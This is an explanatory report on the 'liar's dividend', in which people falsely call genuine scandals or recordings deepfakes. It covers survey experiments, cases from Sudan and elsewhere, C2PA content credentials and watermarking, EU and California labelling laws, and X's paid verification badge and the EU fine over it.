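Politicians who falsely called a scandal fake gained support among people who had only read about it. On the question with the largest change, average support rose by 0.26 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.29 in the fourth. In the first experiment, 44 per cent of readers opposed a politician who stayed silent, compared with 32 to 34 per cent when the politician called the story fake.

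Much of the gain came from opponents becoming neutral. Among independents in the fifth experiment, the share who opposed the politician fell from 53 to 35 per cent after the uncertainty reply, according to the paper's *Supporting Material*. The neutral share rose from 31 to 44 per cent, while the share who would support him or her rose only from 16 to 21 per cent. This shift may be enough for a politician who only needs the scandal to fade.

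Schiff and colleagues expected uncertainty to work best on independents and rallying to work best on the politician's own party. Rallying did raise support most within the party, by 0.28 standard deviations, but it also raised support by 0.17 standard deviations among supporters of the opposing party, even though it might have annoyed them. Uncertainty worked no better on independents than on the politician's own party.

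### Belief, trust and apologies

People may have supported the politician more because they no longer believed the story, but the evidence is mixed. Three of the experiments found no significant change in belief. In those experiments, researchers asked whether "the story about the politician" was true, and some participants may have been unsure whether this meant the scandal or the politician's version of it. In the fifth experiment, they asked whether the politician "really said" the words. When the politician stayed silent, 44 per cent thought so, compared with 36 per cent after the uncertainty reply and 35 per cent after the rallying one. Some people may also have forgiven a politician they still thought guilty, perhaps because they liked seeing someone stand up to the press.

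The lies did not significantly reduce trust in the media compared with silence. Trust was already low, with only 23 to 33 per cent of people in the silent groups saying they trusted the media, and one lie about one story may be too little to change that. Trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after the uncertainty reply than after an apology, but the apology may have raised trust by confirming that the journalists were right.

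That last comparison comes from the third experiment, which replaced silence with an apology and a plain denial. The uncertainty reply earned 0.10 standard deviations more support than the apology, so a guilty politician did better by lying than by owning up. But it did not do significantly better than the plain denial. Politicians have always been able to deny things, and Schiff and colleagues accept that the liar's dividend may be no larger today than it was in the past. Plain denials may also work better than they once did because people have heard so much about fake news. One experiment from 2021 can't distinguish between these explanations, and it used only text, which a politician can deny without explaining away a recording.

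### Can video still protect the truth?

Chesney and Citron were worried about deepfakes, but the lie was least effective against video. In February 2021, neither reply helped a politician when participants had seen video of the remark. In November 2022, blaming opponents did help. Between the two experiments, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22 to 8 per cent. Growing awareness is one possible reason for the change, but the later experiment also took place just after an election, when partisan feeling was high, and recruited participants through a different company.

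The politician's replies also weren't quite equivalent, because alleging that someone had deepfaked a video is a bolder claim than saying that a text story was false.

Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, suspected that familiarity had also made the videos harder to discredit, since participants had found half of them somewhat familiar. In early 2024 they showed 182 people in Germany a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring their words, with the claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read a statement that either called the clip a deepfake or apologised. On a seven-point scale, those who read the lie rated the two politicians' leadership at 4.39 and 4.07, compared with 2.97 and 3.01 after the apology. They were also more inclined to think someone had manipulated the video. As in the American experiments,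 the lie had no direct effect on trust in the media.

This is a much larger dividend than Schiff and colleagues found, but comparing the lie with an apology favours the lie. Slurred speech can have several causes, and an apology confirms the damaging one. Without a group that saw no reply, we can't tell how much the lie helped and how much the apology hurt. The belief that the video was manipulated accounted for only about a sixth of the difference in ratings. Most participants were students, and all were judging foreign politicians they could not vote for.

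Both sets of experiments are also older than today's video generators. Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) reports that AI-generated falsehoods now make up nearly a quarter of everything the charity checks. In CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*, Hany Farid estimates that half of the content people widely view online is fake. Fact-checkers choose suspicious items and Farid's figure covers all kinds of content, so neither figure is the chance that a given clip of a politician is fake. But people who hear such figures are likely to find the claim "it's AI" more plausible. In Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes*, the Schiffs suggest that falsely calling a real video fake may work better as awareness of deepfakes grows.

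There are two reasons to be cautious about this. Among supporters of the opposing party, blaming enemies worked better on people who knew less about deepfakes, so people who know more may also learn to recognise the excuse. When Clark and Lewandowsky warned people that a video was fake, most still relied on what it showed, including people who believed the warning. A genuine video may therefore still hurt a politician who persuades voters that it is fake, although no politician made that claim in the experiment.

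Still, the 2021 finding is weak support for relying on video now, because the people studied could reasonably assume that a convincing fake was hard to make. If that assumption protected video, the recordings that Rini hoped would keep speakers honest are already less able to do so.

### A leaked recording in Sudan

In 2023 a recording circulated in Sudan in which the politician Mubarak Ardol and two associates, Nour Al-Daem Taha and Abdelwahab Jameel, expressed embarrassing views about the 2018 revolution and leading political figures. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2026) describes Ardol's response, which he posted on Twitter on 16 July and called a "Joint Public Statement". He said that opponents had generated the recording with AI, using publicly available samples of the men's voices, and that "It is now easy to imitate anyone's voice". Investigations found that the recording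 was authentic. Ardol's statement combined both routes that Schiff and colleagues had tested.

Mohamed classified 105 of the most-liked comments and found that 91.4 per cent distrusted Ardol's statement and 1.9 per cent trusted it. Of the reasons given in the distrustful comments, 35 per cent were doubts that AI had made the recording. One person pointed out that a satnav was audible in the background and that two of the voices overlapped, which seemed beyond AI at the time. Others told Ardol to stand by his words or brought up his reputation. One commenter said that a forger might have bothered with someone of real influence, "But you're nothing." Like Tesla's lawyers, this commenter estimated f from the speaker's fame, but reached the opposite conclusion.

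People may have rejected Ardol's claim largely because they already disliked him, so its failure doesn't show that Sudanese audiences are good at telling real recordings from fake ones. Mohamed also studied replies to a tweet by an Israeli news presenter, who had shared an AI-generated recording of Sudan's army chief apparently planning attacks on civilians. Again, most commenters (82.1 per cent) were distrustful, but only a tenth of their reasons mentioned AI, while more than a third were about the presenter's motives or reputation. Some commenters even accepted the recording and defended what the general seemed to say.

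The comments also can't show whether Ardol kept any support, because people who quietly gave him the benefit of the doubt had no need to reply. The satnav and overlapping voices were his critics' best technical evidence that the conversation was real, but they would be much weaker evidence today.

### Disputed signs of life

Sometimes people other than the person in a recording call it fake. Early in Sudan's civil war, supporters of the army spread the false story that Hemedti, who leads the rival Rapid Support Forces, was dead and that new footage of him was AI-generated. In a survey by the Sudanese fact-checking organisation Beam Reports, 47.4 per cent of the 378 respondents who had seen a video of him after hearing the claim that he was dead either distrusted the video or weren't sure about it.

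Benjamin Netanyahu had a similar problem in 2026, during the war with Iran. At a press conference, a trick of the light made him appear to have a sixth finger, a common error in older AI-generated images, and rumours spread that he was dead. Βλαχάκης describes how Netanyahu posted a video from a café, raising both hands so that viewers could count his fingers. Some viewers then asked why his cup stayed full after a large gulp. The video was genuine, but one detection tool rated it 96.9 per cent likely to be AI, while others disagreed.

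Many of these doubters were probably sincere. Mohamed uses the term "perceived deepfake" for a genuine recording that the public believes is fake, and thinks wishful thinking contributed to that belief in Hemedti's case. But people who sincerely spread a claim can still benefit someone who started it dishonestly. In Gabon, the claim that a video of the president in good health was a deepfake helped provoke an attempted coup.

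The usual remedy for a fake is a denial from the person impersonated. For example, a candidate can appear and deny a faked withdrawal. This remedy is weak when people doubt that a leader is alive, because most of them can see the leader's denial only in another recording, which they may also doubt.

### Officials, doctors and broadcasters

A trusted intermediary can also tell this lie. Suppose a health official says on video that a town's water is safe, and people who drink it fall ill. If the official then falsely claims that the video was a deepfake, anyone who believes the claim will blame an impersonator for an authentic message and go on trusting an unreliable source.

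The possibility of such lies makes honest denials less useful. Catherine Connolly's denial was strong evidence that the RTÉ bulletin was fake because a candidate who had withdrawn would have had no reason to hide it, so d in the formula was close to zero. A doctor who says a supplement advertisement is fake is also believable if she has never sold anything, but her denial is weaker evidence if she had a contract with the company and a regulator has started asking questions.

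A critic who calls a genuine broadcast fake could mean that the broadcaster never issued it or that the footage in it is false. RTÉ can answer the first accusation by confirming the broadcast on its own website, but that doesn't answer the second, which is about RTÉ's reliability. In 2017 Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, responded to pictures of police violence in Catalonia by saying he had seen "fake photos" dating back to 2012. Even if some of the pictures were old, that was no reason to doubt the others.

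Vague accusations are especially hard to answer. *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026) criticises the French president for not specifying which images he meant when he said that foreign leaders had amplified AI-generated imagery of the October 2026 riots. This doesn't show that Macron disowned any genuine footage, but nobody can check a claim about unnamed images, and viewers may apply it to whichever ones they dislike.

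The experiments provide little evidence about any of this. Schiff and colleagues cropped the news banners out of their videos so that participants would concentrate on the politician, and asked only about trust in the media as a whole. They suggest that the damage might fall on particular news organisations, which they did not ask about. Like Grohmann and colleagues, they tested only politicians, whom many people already expect to lie. If listeners use anything like the formula, a doctor or a public official with a good reputation should get a larger dividend, because people will think such a person unlikely to dismiss real evidence as fake. Researchers could test this by attributing the same false denial to a politician and to a doctor whom participants already trust.

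### Do fact-checks cancel the dividend?

In their second experiment, Schiff and colleagues followed some of the uncertainty replies with a statement from a non-partisan fact-checking organisation, which said it had found evidence that the politician did make the comments. Compared with silence, the lie raised support by 0.08 standard deviations without the fact-check and left it 0.01 lower with the fact-check. This is encouraging, but the original gain was only borderline significant, so the fact-check had little to remove.

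The conditions also favoured the fact-check, which appeared immediately and went unanswered. The scandals involved former politicians whom few participants would have felt strongly about, whereas a politician in office could reply to the fact-checkers or drown them out. People may also not look for corrections, since fewer than 2 per cent of participants clicked on links to advice about spotting fake news and deepfakes.

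Fact-checks have a more mixed record with actual fakes. *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,085 people in which fake scandal videos substantially damaged an innocent politician's reputation and journalists' fact-checks reduced the damage. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes a week-long experiment in 2021 with over 3,000 American and Dutch adults, in which fact-checks did not fully undo the harm. An honest politician may therefore remain worse off after a correction, even if it is enough to deny a dishonest one the liar's dividend.

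Mohamed reports that fact-checks in Sudan reach far fewer people than the material they correct, and that readers who dislike a finding often accuse the fact-checkers of bias. The public may then treat the correction as one more partisan claim.

Fact-checkers also have a harder job when the evidence is a recording. The scandals in Schiff and colleagues' test were written reports about remarks the politicians had made years earlier, so a fact-checker could point to the public record. To show that a newly leaked video is real, a fact-checker may need the original file, a second camera angle or a witness. Detection software is quicker, but it can help the liar. Anyone who wanted to dismiss Netanyahu's café video could quote a detector's score of 96.9 per cent, and many people would find that more impressive than a careful account of why the score was wrong.

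## What signed provenance proves and where it fails

Detection software examines a finished recording and estimates how likely it is to be fake. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, suggests that the company's detectors could be about 95 per cent accurate if the fake came from a known AI system and nobody had tried to fool them. Off-the-shelf detectors have scored below 70 per cent on difficult tests. If one clip in a hundred is fake, even a detector that correctly judges 95 per cent of both fakes and genuine clips will flag about five genuine clips for every fake it catches.

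The alternative is to record where a file came from when someone creates it. This history is called provenance, and Content Credentials are an open standard for attaching it to a file. The standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Microsoft helped found and which now has over 300 members. A viewer's software can check a credential without analyzing the pictures or sound.

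### How a credential works

A credential depends on hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file. One common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into one of 2²⁵⁶ possible codes, a total that is 78 digits long. The same file always gives the same code, but changing a single pixel in an image gives a completely different one. Two people can therefore check whether their files are identical by comparing codes.

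A digital signature shows who approved some data. The signer has two linked keys, which are very large numbers. The signer keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to everyone. Software uses the private key to make a signature, and anyone can check it with the public key:

signature = Sign(private key, data)

Verify(public key, data, signature) = valid or invalid

A signature check fails if anyone has changed the data since it was signed. A forger can copy a broadcaster's logo after seeing it once, but a signature is different for every file, so even a forger who has seen a thousand signatures should not be able to forge one for a new file.

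C2PA (2025) describes how the pieces fit together. When a newsroom exports a video, its software does the following:

1. It calculates a hash of the video.
2. It writes statements about the video, which C2PA calls assertions. Every credential must include the hash and a list of actions such as "created", "edited" or "published".
3. It gathers the statements into a "claim" and signs it with the private key.
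4. If it is online, it can ask an independent authority to confirm the time. It then usually stores the credential inside the video file.

A public key is only a number, so viewers also need to know whose it is. A certificate authority checks who the signer is and issues a certificate, a signed document that links the key to a name. Web browsers use the same kind of certificate to check a bank's website. C2PA keeps a trust list of authorities that meet its rules. Certificates expire, and an authority can revoke one early if somebody steals the key. The confirmed time lets software check whether a certificate was still valid when the signer used it.

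Most news videos contain older material. A video's credential lists that material as "ingredients" and records whether each one passed its own checks. A viewer can then trace a bulletin back to the camera footage if every program that handled the footage supported the standard.

The viewer's software then recalculates the hash, compares it with the signed one, checks the signature, and follows the certificate back to the trust list. In C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026), a result of "valid" means that nobody has altered the file or its credential, though the signer may not be on the trust list. "Trusted" means that the signer is also on the list. The software may also find no credential.

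### From the newsroom to the phone

Suppose a leading candidate really withdraws from an election, and a broadcaster films her announcement with a camera that signs its footage, such as Sony's PXW-Z300, released in 2025. An editor cuts the footage and adds captions and the newsreader's introduction. The editing software makes a new credential that lists the camera footage as an ingredient. The broadcaster then signs the finished bulletin in its own name and publishes it.

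Aoife watches the bulletin in the broadcaster's app, which reads credentials. She can conclude that somebody with the broadcaster's private key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since.

Brian sees the same bulletin on a social media site. The site has reduced the resolution to save data and dropped the credential, so his phone finds none. C2PA says this kind of loss is common on social media, and taking a screenshot has the same effect. If the site had left the old credential on the smaller video, the hash would no longer match, and Brian's phone would report the genuine bulletin as altered.

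A friend sends Ciara a fake bulletin with the right set, logo and newsreader. The forger can't sign as the broadcaster and has left the credential out. Ciara's phone therefore finds no credential, the same result Brian's phone gives for his genuine bulletin.

The forger could instead have signed the fake with a different certificate. Ciara's phone might then show a valid credential, and she would have to notice that the name on it wasn't the broadcaster's. Viewers of the fake RTÉ bulletin could similarly have noticed that the account was called "RTÉ News AI".

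Television viewers may not receive a credential. 小寺 (2026) reports in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報 「本物の映像」をどう証明するか、AIと戦争が変えた「C2PA」の意義* that Japanese broadcasters can't send one over the air. But viewers already know which channel they are watching. Credentials are most useful for clips that have left their original channel, but those clips are also the most likely to have lost them.

Aoife gains a lot from the signature. In the earlier example of a surprise withdrawal, a 1 per cent chance of a fake left the viewer only 49 per cent sure of the story. If the signature rules out a fake, she can be 99 per cent sure. Her remaining doubt is that the broadcaster may have made a mistake, which a signature can't rule out.

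### Who signed and whether it is true

C2PA says that a credential doesn't show whether the information in it is true. The signer writes the statements, and the software checks only that nobody has changed them. Young and colleagues say that the content, too, deserves only as much trust as its signer. If CNN unknowingly broadcasts a stranger's fake footage, CNN's signature on the programme will still be valid. The conspiracy theorist Alex Jones could sign every programme he makes, and the signatures would correctly show that the programmes were his.

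As this report uses the terms, a signature is evidence of authenticity, not reliability. "Trusted" is therefore an unfortunate name for the best result, because people could easily think it means the signer is usually right.

The confirmed time shows that a file existed by a certain moment, but not that the events in it were recent. Somebody could sign a ten-year-old flood video this afternoon and get this afternoon's date. A credential would still help with the old evacuation video reposted with the caption "tonight". If the mayor's office had signed the video when it first came out, and the copy still had its credential, viewers could see the original date.

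Signatures also make it harder to disown a genuine recording. Young and colleagues consider signing the original file the only trustworthy protection against false claims that real media is fake. A health official who had signed a video saying the water was safe could hardly call it a deepfake later without also claiming that someone had stolen the signing key. But people sign what they want to publish, and the recordings that embarrass politicians usually come from someone else, who may not have a device that signs recordings or may need to stay anonymous.

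Masnick, who writes for the technology site Techdirt, describes a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS. A documentary filmmaker uses editing software that adds credentials because her distributors require it. She entered her name, email address and country when she installed it. She later films evidence of wrongdoing by a company and wants to give the footage to reporters anonymously. The provenance data could identify her even though she hasn't used AI. She would be wise to remove it, but the reporters would then have important, genuine footage with no credential.

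### How many files have one

The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for the news industry, runs a project called Metawatch that fetches images from websites and checks them for credentials. According to IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*, 15 of the 6,845 images (0.22 per cent) in the run of 1 July 2026 had credentials. That was up from 4 in mid-May and 5 in early June, but the numbers are too small to show a trend.

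Four of the 15 came from IPTC's own website, and the rest came from news sites in countries including Kazakhstan, Mauritania, Chad and Japan. The published results don't explain how IPTC chose the sites, so 0.22 per cent is not an estimate for news in general. The figure also covers only still images on websites, not video or social media.

For impersonation, who signed the images matters more than how many were signed. OpenAI signed six of the images, IPTC four, Adobe three and Canva two. No newspaper or broadcaster signed any. OpenAI, Adobe and Canva make software, so their signatures show which tool somebody used, not who published the result. If a newspaper and a forger both use OpenAI's image generator, OpenAI could be the signer for both. CAWG, an extension to the standard, lets journalists and artists attach their own identities.

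Two of the 15 credentials also failed their checks, one because its certificate had expired and the other because the image had changed after signing. IPTC says such changes usually happen when a delivery network recompresses the image.

C2PA's own figures sound much more impressive. It began testing products for conformance in June 2025, and by 14 May 2026 it had passed 54 products from 31 companies, with over 120 more companies interested. *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026*, from the Content Authenticity Initiative, an industry group that promotes the standard, reports more than 6,000 members and points out that Google's Pixel 10 phone has brought credentials to millions of people. In October 2026 the British government started a trial of credentials on some of its own content. Government Communications' *Content Credentials* announced the trial as a way for the public, journalists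 and fact-checkers to confirm that material really came from government.

These figures are consistent with IPTC's because they count products and members instead of files. A newspaper's photographers may all have cameras that can sign their photos, but readers will see no credentials if the paper's website strips them out.

### What a missing credential shows

A missing credential is stronger evidence of a fake when more genuine files arrive with one. Let c be the share of a broadcaster's genuine bulletins that still have a credential when they reach the viewer, and suppose no forger can sign as the broadcaster. A missing credential then multiplies the odds that a bulletin is genuine by 1 − c. The table shows the results for the surprise withdrawal, again assuming a 1 per cent chance of a fake.

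| Genuine bulletins that arrive with a credential (c) | Probability of the withdrawal if there is no credential |
|---|---|
| 0.22% | 49% |
| 50% | 32% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 1% |

At the rate IPTC found, a missing credential makes almost no difference. C2PA advises people to be cautious about content without a credential, which in IPTC's sample would mean 6,830 of the 6,845 images. The advice would be much more useful if 90 per cent of genuine bulletins arrived with one. If 99 per cent did, seeing an unsigned bulletin would not make the viewer any more inclined to believe in the withdrawal.

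Young and colleagues expect viewers to grow more suspicious of unsigned media as credentials spread, and they worry about people who film human rights abuses without the equipment to sign their footage. Widespread signing would better protect viewers from forgers, but it would also make honest unsigned footage easier to dismiss.

The value of c also depends on where the bulletin appears. For the same bulletin, it could be close to 100 per cent in the broadcaster's own app and close to zero on a site that strips credentials. Ciara's missing credential would be alarming in the app but would mean very little in a message from a friend. LinkedIn and YouTube both display credentials, though Young and colleagues found that platforms show them in vastly different ways. Most viewers can't tell how many credentials a particular site removes.

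### Watermarks and fingerprints

Watermarks and fingerprints can reconnect a file with a credential it has lost. An invisible watermark is a set of tiny changes to the picture or sound that software can detect but people can't. It can hold very little data, often just an identification number that leads to a copy of the credential in an online database. It is meant to survive screenshots and re-recording.

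A fingerprint requires no change to the file. Software calculates it from how the file looks or sounds, much as a music app recognises a song from a few seconds of it. Resizing a video changes its hash completely but hardly changes its fingerprint. But two different videos may have matching fingerprints, so C2PA recommends that a person check any match.

Watermarks have weaknesses too. Young and colleagues cite researchers who removed watermarks almost perfectly with little damage to the picture or sound. A forger can also sometimes add a genuine source's watermark to a fake, so a watermark alone can't prove that a broadcaster issued a video.

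The Microsoft team considered a company that uses all three techniques on media it creates and signs in a secure online system. They identified 60 combinations of results, allowing for errors and attacks. Only 20 gave high confidence. In those, either the attached credential passes every check, or a watermark leads to a stored credential whose hash matches the file.

The hash therefore has to match in both situations, which is a serious limit for someone like Brian. If his bulletin had a watermark, his phone could find the broadcaster's record, but the hash wouldn't match the smaller video. The mismatch wouldn't show whether the site had only shrunk the bulletin or a forger had altered it. Young and colleagues recommend that public tools leave out uncertain results like this one, or at least set them apart clearly, and that forensic investigators have access to these results. A journalist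 could use the watermark match to find the original and compare it with the copy.

Young and colleagues suggest that platforms explore adding their own credential when they change a video. The site could check the broadcaster's signature when the bulletin arrived, shrink the video, and sign the new version with the original listed as an ingredient. Brian would then also be relying on the site, but only to report honestly what it had done to the file.

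### Stolen keys and weak checks

Anyone who steals a private key can sign fakes that pass every check. Young and colleagues describe an attack in which someone makes an AI image, removes its marks by taking a screen capture, and signs the result with a certificate stolen from a device, adding a statement that a camera took the picture. The main defence is to revoke the certificate as soon as somebody discovers the theft.

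In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) found that this defence didn't work. They studied version 2.2 of the C2PA standard, an early version of its conformance programme, and several programs that check credentials. Because the rules on revocation were inadequate, approved programs accepted files signed with certificates already known to be compromised.

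Golaszewski and colleagues also found that different programs gave different results for the same credential, and that an attacker could alter the confirmed time. The credential usually sits inside the file, so the hash has to skip part of the file, and an attacker could change that part without being detected. C2PA was also approving products without any technical review, which makes its count of 54 less reassuring. They conclude that the system does not yet provide the guarantees people would need to rely on it.

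Some of this is already out of date. C2PA adopted several of the suggested improvements in version 2.3, Google adopted some in the Pixel 10 Pro, and the standard has since reached version 2.4. Better rules and software can fix faults like these, but a signature still can't show that a report is true.

Security also depends on where the signing happens. A company can closely guard the keys and software in its own data centre. The owner of an ordinary computer can change any program on it, including the one that writes credentials, so a valid signature may accompany false statements. Phones protect their software better, and cameras need a secure chip. Young and colleagues, whose employer helped create the standard, conclude that conventional cameras and recorders without a connection can't provide high-confidence results. Since version 2.3, certificates can record how secure the signing device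 was, but C2PA hasn't decided how to show this to viewers.

An attacker can mislead people with an accurate credential. Suppose an opponent takes a genuine photograph of a politician and uses an AI tool to retouch a patch of wall behind her. The tool correctly records the AI edit. If a website reduces that record to an "AI" label, viewers may dismiss the whole photograph. A politician could use the same tactic to disown a real picture. Young and colleagues recommend showing which part of an image changed, along with a small copy of the original, so viewers can see that only the wall is different.

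### What people make of the labels

Credentials help the public only if people notice them and understand what they mean. Young and colleagues leave detailed studies of this to later research and call for evidence-based display standards. In its guidance, C2PA accepts that most people won't yet recognise its "Cr" icon and advises publishers to put an explanation near it.

Checking a file can also take effort. In the British trial, people can use a separate tool, such as Adobe's Inspect, to see who created an item and whether anyone edited it. Few people are likely to bother, since hardly anyone in the liar's dividend experiments even clicked on links to advice about spotting fakes. Journalists and fact-checkers have more reason to look, and the public could benefit from their checks without opening a credential.

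A visible label may not remove much doubt either. In the experiment with an article from *The Conversation*, printing the photographer's name under a real picture made readers only slightly less likely to think the picture was AI-generated. A printed credit is much weaker evidence than a signed credential, since anyone can type a name. But many readers may not know the difference, and would then react to both in much the same way.

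Other people may trust a label too much. A forger can draw the "Cr" icon or a green tick into the corner of a fake video. To spot the fake, a viewer would have to know that the app or website displays the real icon, which opens a record when clicked. Even a real icon could mislead people if they took it as approval of the content. Any experiment on this should include false reports with valid signatures, because if all the reports were true, trusting every label would look like good judgement.

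Professionals may need similar advice. CITP's *Newsroom Guide for Authentication and Verification in the AI Age* (2026), which grew out of a Princeton workshop, urges newsrooms not to treat results from such tools as definitive proof that something is "real" or "fake".

### Laws that require marking

Several governments now require AI companies to mark what their systems produce. In the European Union, the main duties come from Article 50 of the AI Act and took effect on 2 August 2026. As the European Commission explains, companies that provide generative AI must mark its output so that software can detect it. People and organisations that use AI must disclose that deepfakes are artificial. They must also disclose when text that informs the public about matters of public interest is AI-written, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

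Systems already on the market when the Act's marking rules took effect in August had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to the European Commission's Q&A page *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. That grace period has ended. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, puts the maximum fine for providers who fail to mark their output at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. An amendment in July postponed other parts of the Act, but the law firm Cobalt notes that it did not change the August date for these duties.

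Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code, which about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. The code generally requires more than one kind of mark because no single technique is enough, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. Providers add signed metadata and an invisible watermark, and may also keep fingerprints or logs. The code doesn't name a standard for the metadata, but IPTC (2026) says that only C2PA's fits the description. Plain text can't carry metadata, so the code requires a watermark in any text longer than 200 tokens (words or parts of words), according to Freshfields, another law firm. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that Anthropic has already explained how it will mark text from its Claude models.

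These laws cover whether AI made something, not who issued it. A doctor's approved AI video needs a mark, but an old clip of a mayor with a false caption doesn't, even though the video is authentic and the clip is impersonation. The rules should still help platforms catch some careless forgers, because fakes made with mainstream voice-cloning services should now contain a detectable mark. A forger who uses open-source software can avoid the mark and is unlikely to add the legally required label. If people come to expect marks on AI content, they may even find unmarked fakes more convincing.

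California's law does more to help people like Brian. As Young and colleagues described it in January 2026, while legislators were still amending it, the law will require large platforms to look for provenance data, keep it where technically feasible and let users inspect it, starting in January 2027. From 2028, makers of new cameras, phones and recorders for sale in the state will have to let users add provenance data to what they capture.

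Young and colleagues fear that the wording could also lead platforms to display older kinds of metadata, which are unsigned and which anyone can edit. Someone could then change the date on an old photograph of a disaster, and the platform would show the false date as part of the photograph's provenance.

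## Checking the channel and cross-checking the claim

Most genuine clips still reach people without a credential, so anyone who doubts one has to check it another way. Barry Scannell's search after he saw the fake RTÉ bulletin combined two checks. He could learn from RTÉ's website whether RTÉ had issued the report, which is a question of authenticity, and from other news sites whether Catherine Connolly had withdrawn, whoever reported it.

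He could make both checks without studying the newsreader's face. A forger controls everything in a video but can't control which web address the viewer types next. In the example of the surprise withdrawal, judging the voice could only raise the viewer's confidence from 49 per cent to about 68 per cent or lower it to about 32 per cent. Suppose the viewer instead checks the broadcaster's website, which would have reported a real withdrawal by then 95 per cent of the time. If the story is missing, the probability that it is true falls to about 5 per cent. If the story is there, the probability rises to 99 per cent, because it would be false only if the broadcaster had made a mistake.

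### Five checks compared

| Check | What it can establish | Cost to the user | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going to the source's own site or app | Whether the source published the message | A minute or two | The user lands on a copy of the site, or the message was private |
| Calling back on a known number | Whether the source made a call or sent a private message | A few minutes, or a long wait in a queue | The number came from the forger, or nobody answers |
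| Looking for a verified badge | Whatever the platform checked before awarding it | Almost nothing | The platform changes what it checks, or an intruder takes over the account |
| Asking for a phrase agreed in advance | Whether the caller knows the phrase | Some planning, then a few seconds | People forget the phrase or give it away |
| Reading what other outlets say | Whether others support the claim or trust the source | Several minutes | The news is too new or too private, or the outlets are copying one another |

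Calling back works because making the bank's number appear on a customer's phone doesn't let a thief answer when the customer dials that number. The customer has to find the number independently, for example on the back of a bank card. On landlines, some thieves have stayed on the line after the victim hung up, playing a dialling tone so that the victim "called back" the same person. Using a different phone avoids this.

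A source's own channel can also be unreliable, as it was when an intruder took over the Securities and Exchange Commission's X account. But the intruder didn't control the agency's website, so anyone who checked the site would have found no matching announcement.

An agreed phrase suits families and small teams. Shared knowledge can serve the same purpose without planning. In July 2024, a Ferrari executive took a call from someone who sounded like the company's chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The executive asked which book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up. A bank could let each customer choose a phrase that its staff must say, but a thief could get the phrase by calling the customer and the bank at the same time and relaying what each says. Broadcasters can't use this method because a phrase that a million viewers know isn't secret.

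### How the blue tick changed

Looking for a verified badge is the easiest of these checks because the platform has already done the work, but the badge's value depends on what the platform checked. Twitter introduced its blue tick in June 2009 because impostors were opening accounts in celebrities' names. Applicants had to confirm their identity and show that they were well known, and Twitter made sure that the real person or organisation approved of the account. The tick was good evidence of whose account it was, but it didn't show that a post was true.

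The European Union's full decision on the badge, European Commission (2026), describes what happened after Elon Musk bought Twitter, now called X, in October 2022. On 9 November the company began selling the badge for $7.99 a month. Impostors bought it for accounts in the names of Donald Trump, the basketball player LeBron James and the drug company Eli Lilly, among others, and Twitter stopped sales after two days. Sales resumed in December for accounts at least 90 days old with a confirmed phone number. In March 2023 the company announced that people who had earned the badge under the old rules would lose it unless they paid.

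Some invented figures show how much information a badge can lose this way. Suppose 90 per cent of celebrities' real accounts had the old tick, and only 0.1 per cent of their impostors' accounts did. The tick's likelihood ratio was then 900. Once the company started selling the tick, impostors could buy a real one instead of imitating it. If 45 per cent of the real accounts and 15 per cent of the impostors' accounts buy it today, the ratio is 3.

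X still checks subscribers. It compares their names and pictures with those of existing verified accounts, and staff look for signs of impersonation. The European Commission calculated from X's own figures that this review took at most 53 to 79 seconds per account on average. The rules now require an account to be "non-deceptive" rather than "authentic", so an anonymous or fictional account can qualify. If subscribers choose to prove their identity with an official document, the tick's pop-up includes the words "ID verified", but the tick itself looks the same.

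A 2023 study by Madelyne Xiao and colleagues, which the decision cites, found that more than half of respondents thought the tick still required proof of identity. Older people and those with weaker digital skills were somewhat more likely to get this wrong. More people may have learned the new meaning since then, although BEUC, a European consumer organisation, observed in July 2026 that X's users still regularly call accounts with the tick "verified users".

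X states, in a disclosure quoted by Verdict, that paying users get the tick "regardless of perceived notability". But few people are likely to read this explanation. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) notes that reaching it takes three clicks, a pop-up window and a separate help page. X also ranks paying users' replies higher. An impersonator can therefore buy both a tick that used to signal authenticity and a larger audience. According to BEUC, this cost as little as $3 a month in July 2026.

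### The Commission's decision on X

On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, its first penalty under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. X's "verified" badge was one of three breaches, alongside its poor advertising records and its obstruction of researchers seeking public data. The Commission's *Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025) explains that the Act forbids platforms to claim falsely that they have verified users, though it doesn't require them to verify anyone. In principle, X could comply by checking identities properly or by no longer calling unchecked accounts verified.

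The Commission's argument relies on what people had learned to expect. Twitter's users had been able to rely on the tick for 13 years, and other platforms had adopted similar marks with similar meanings. Meta, for example, also sells a badge but requires buyers to show photo identification. X displayed a banner about its policy between May and September 2025, and a company may arguably redefine its own symbol if it tells people. That defence would be stronger if X had also changed how the symbol looked. People glance at a badge to avoid looking anything up, so an explanation elsewhere is unlikely to reach the people it would help most.

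X and Musk appealed against the EU's €120 million fine at its General Court in February 2026 (The Record, *Musk and X launch legal appeal against EU’s record €120 million fine*). In March, X proposed changes to the tick, but the Commission gave no details of them (Bloomberg, *Musk’s X to Alter Verification System in Europe, Commission Says*, 2026). By then X had also paid the fine, without dropping its appeal (TechCentral.ie, *X pays €120m fine to Europe over Digital Services Act violation*, 2026).

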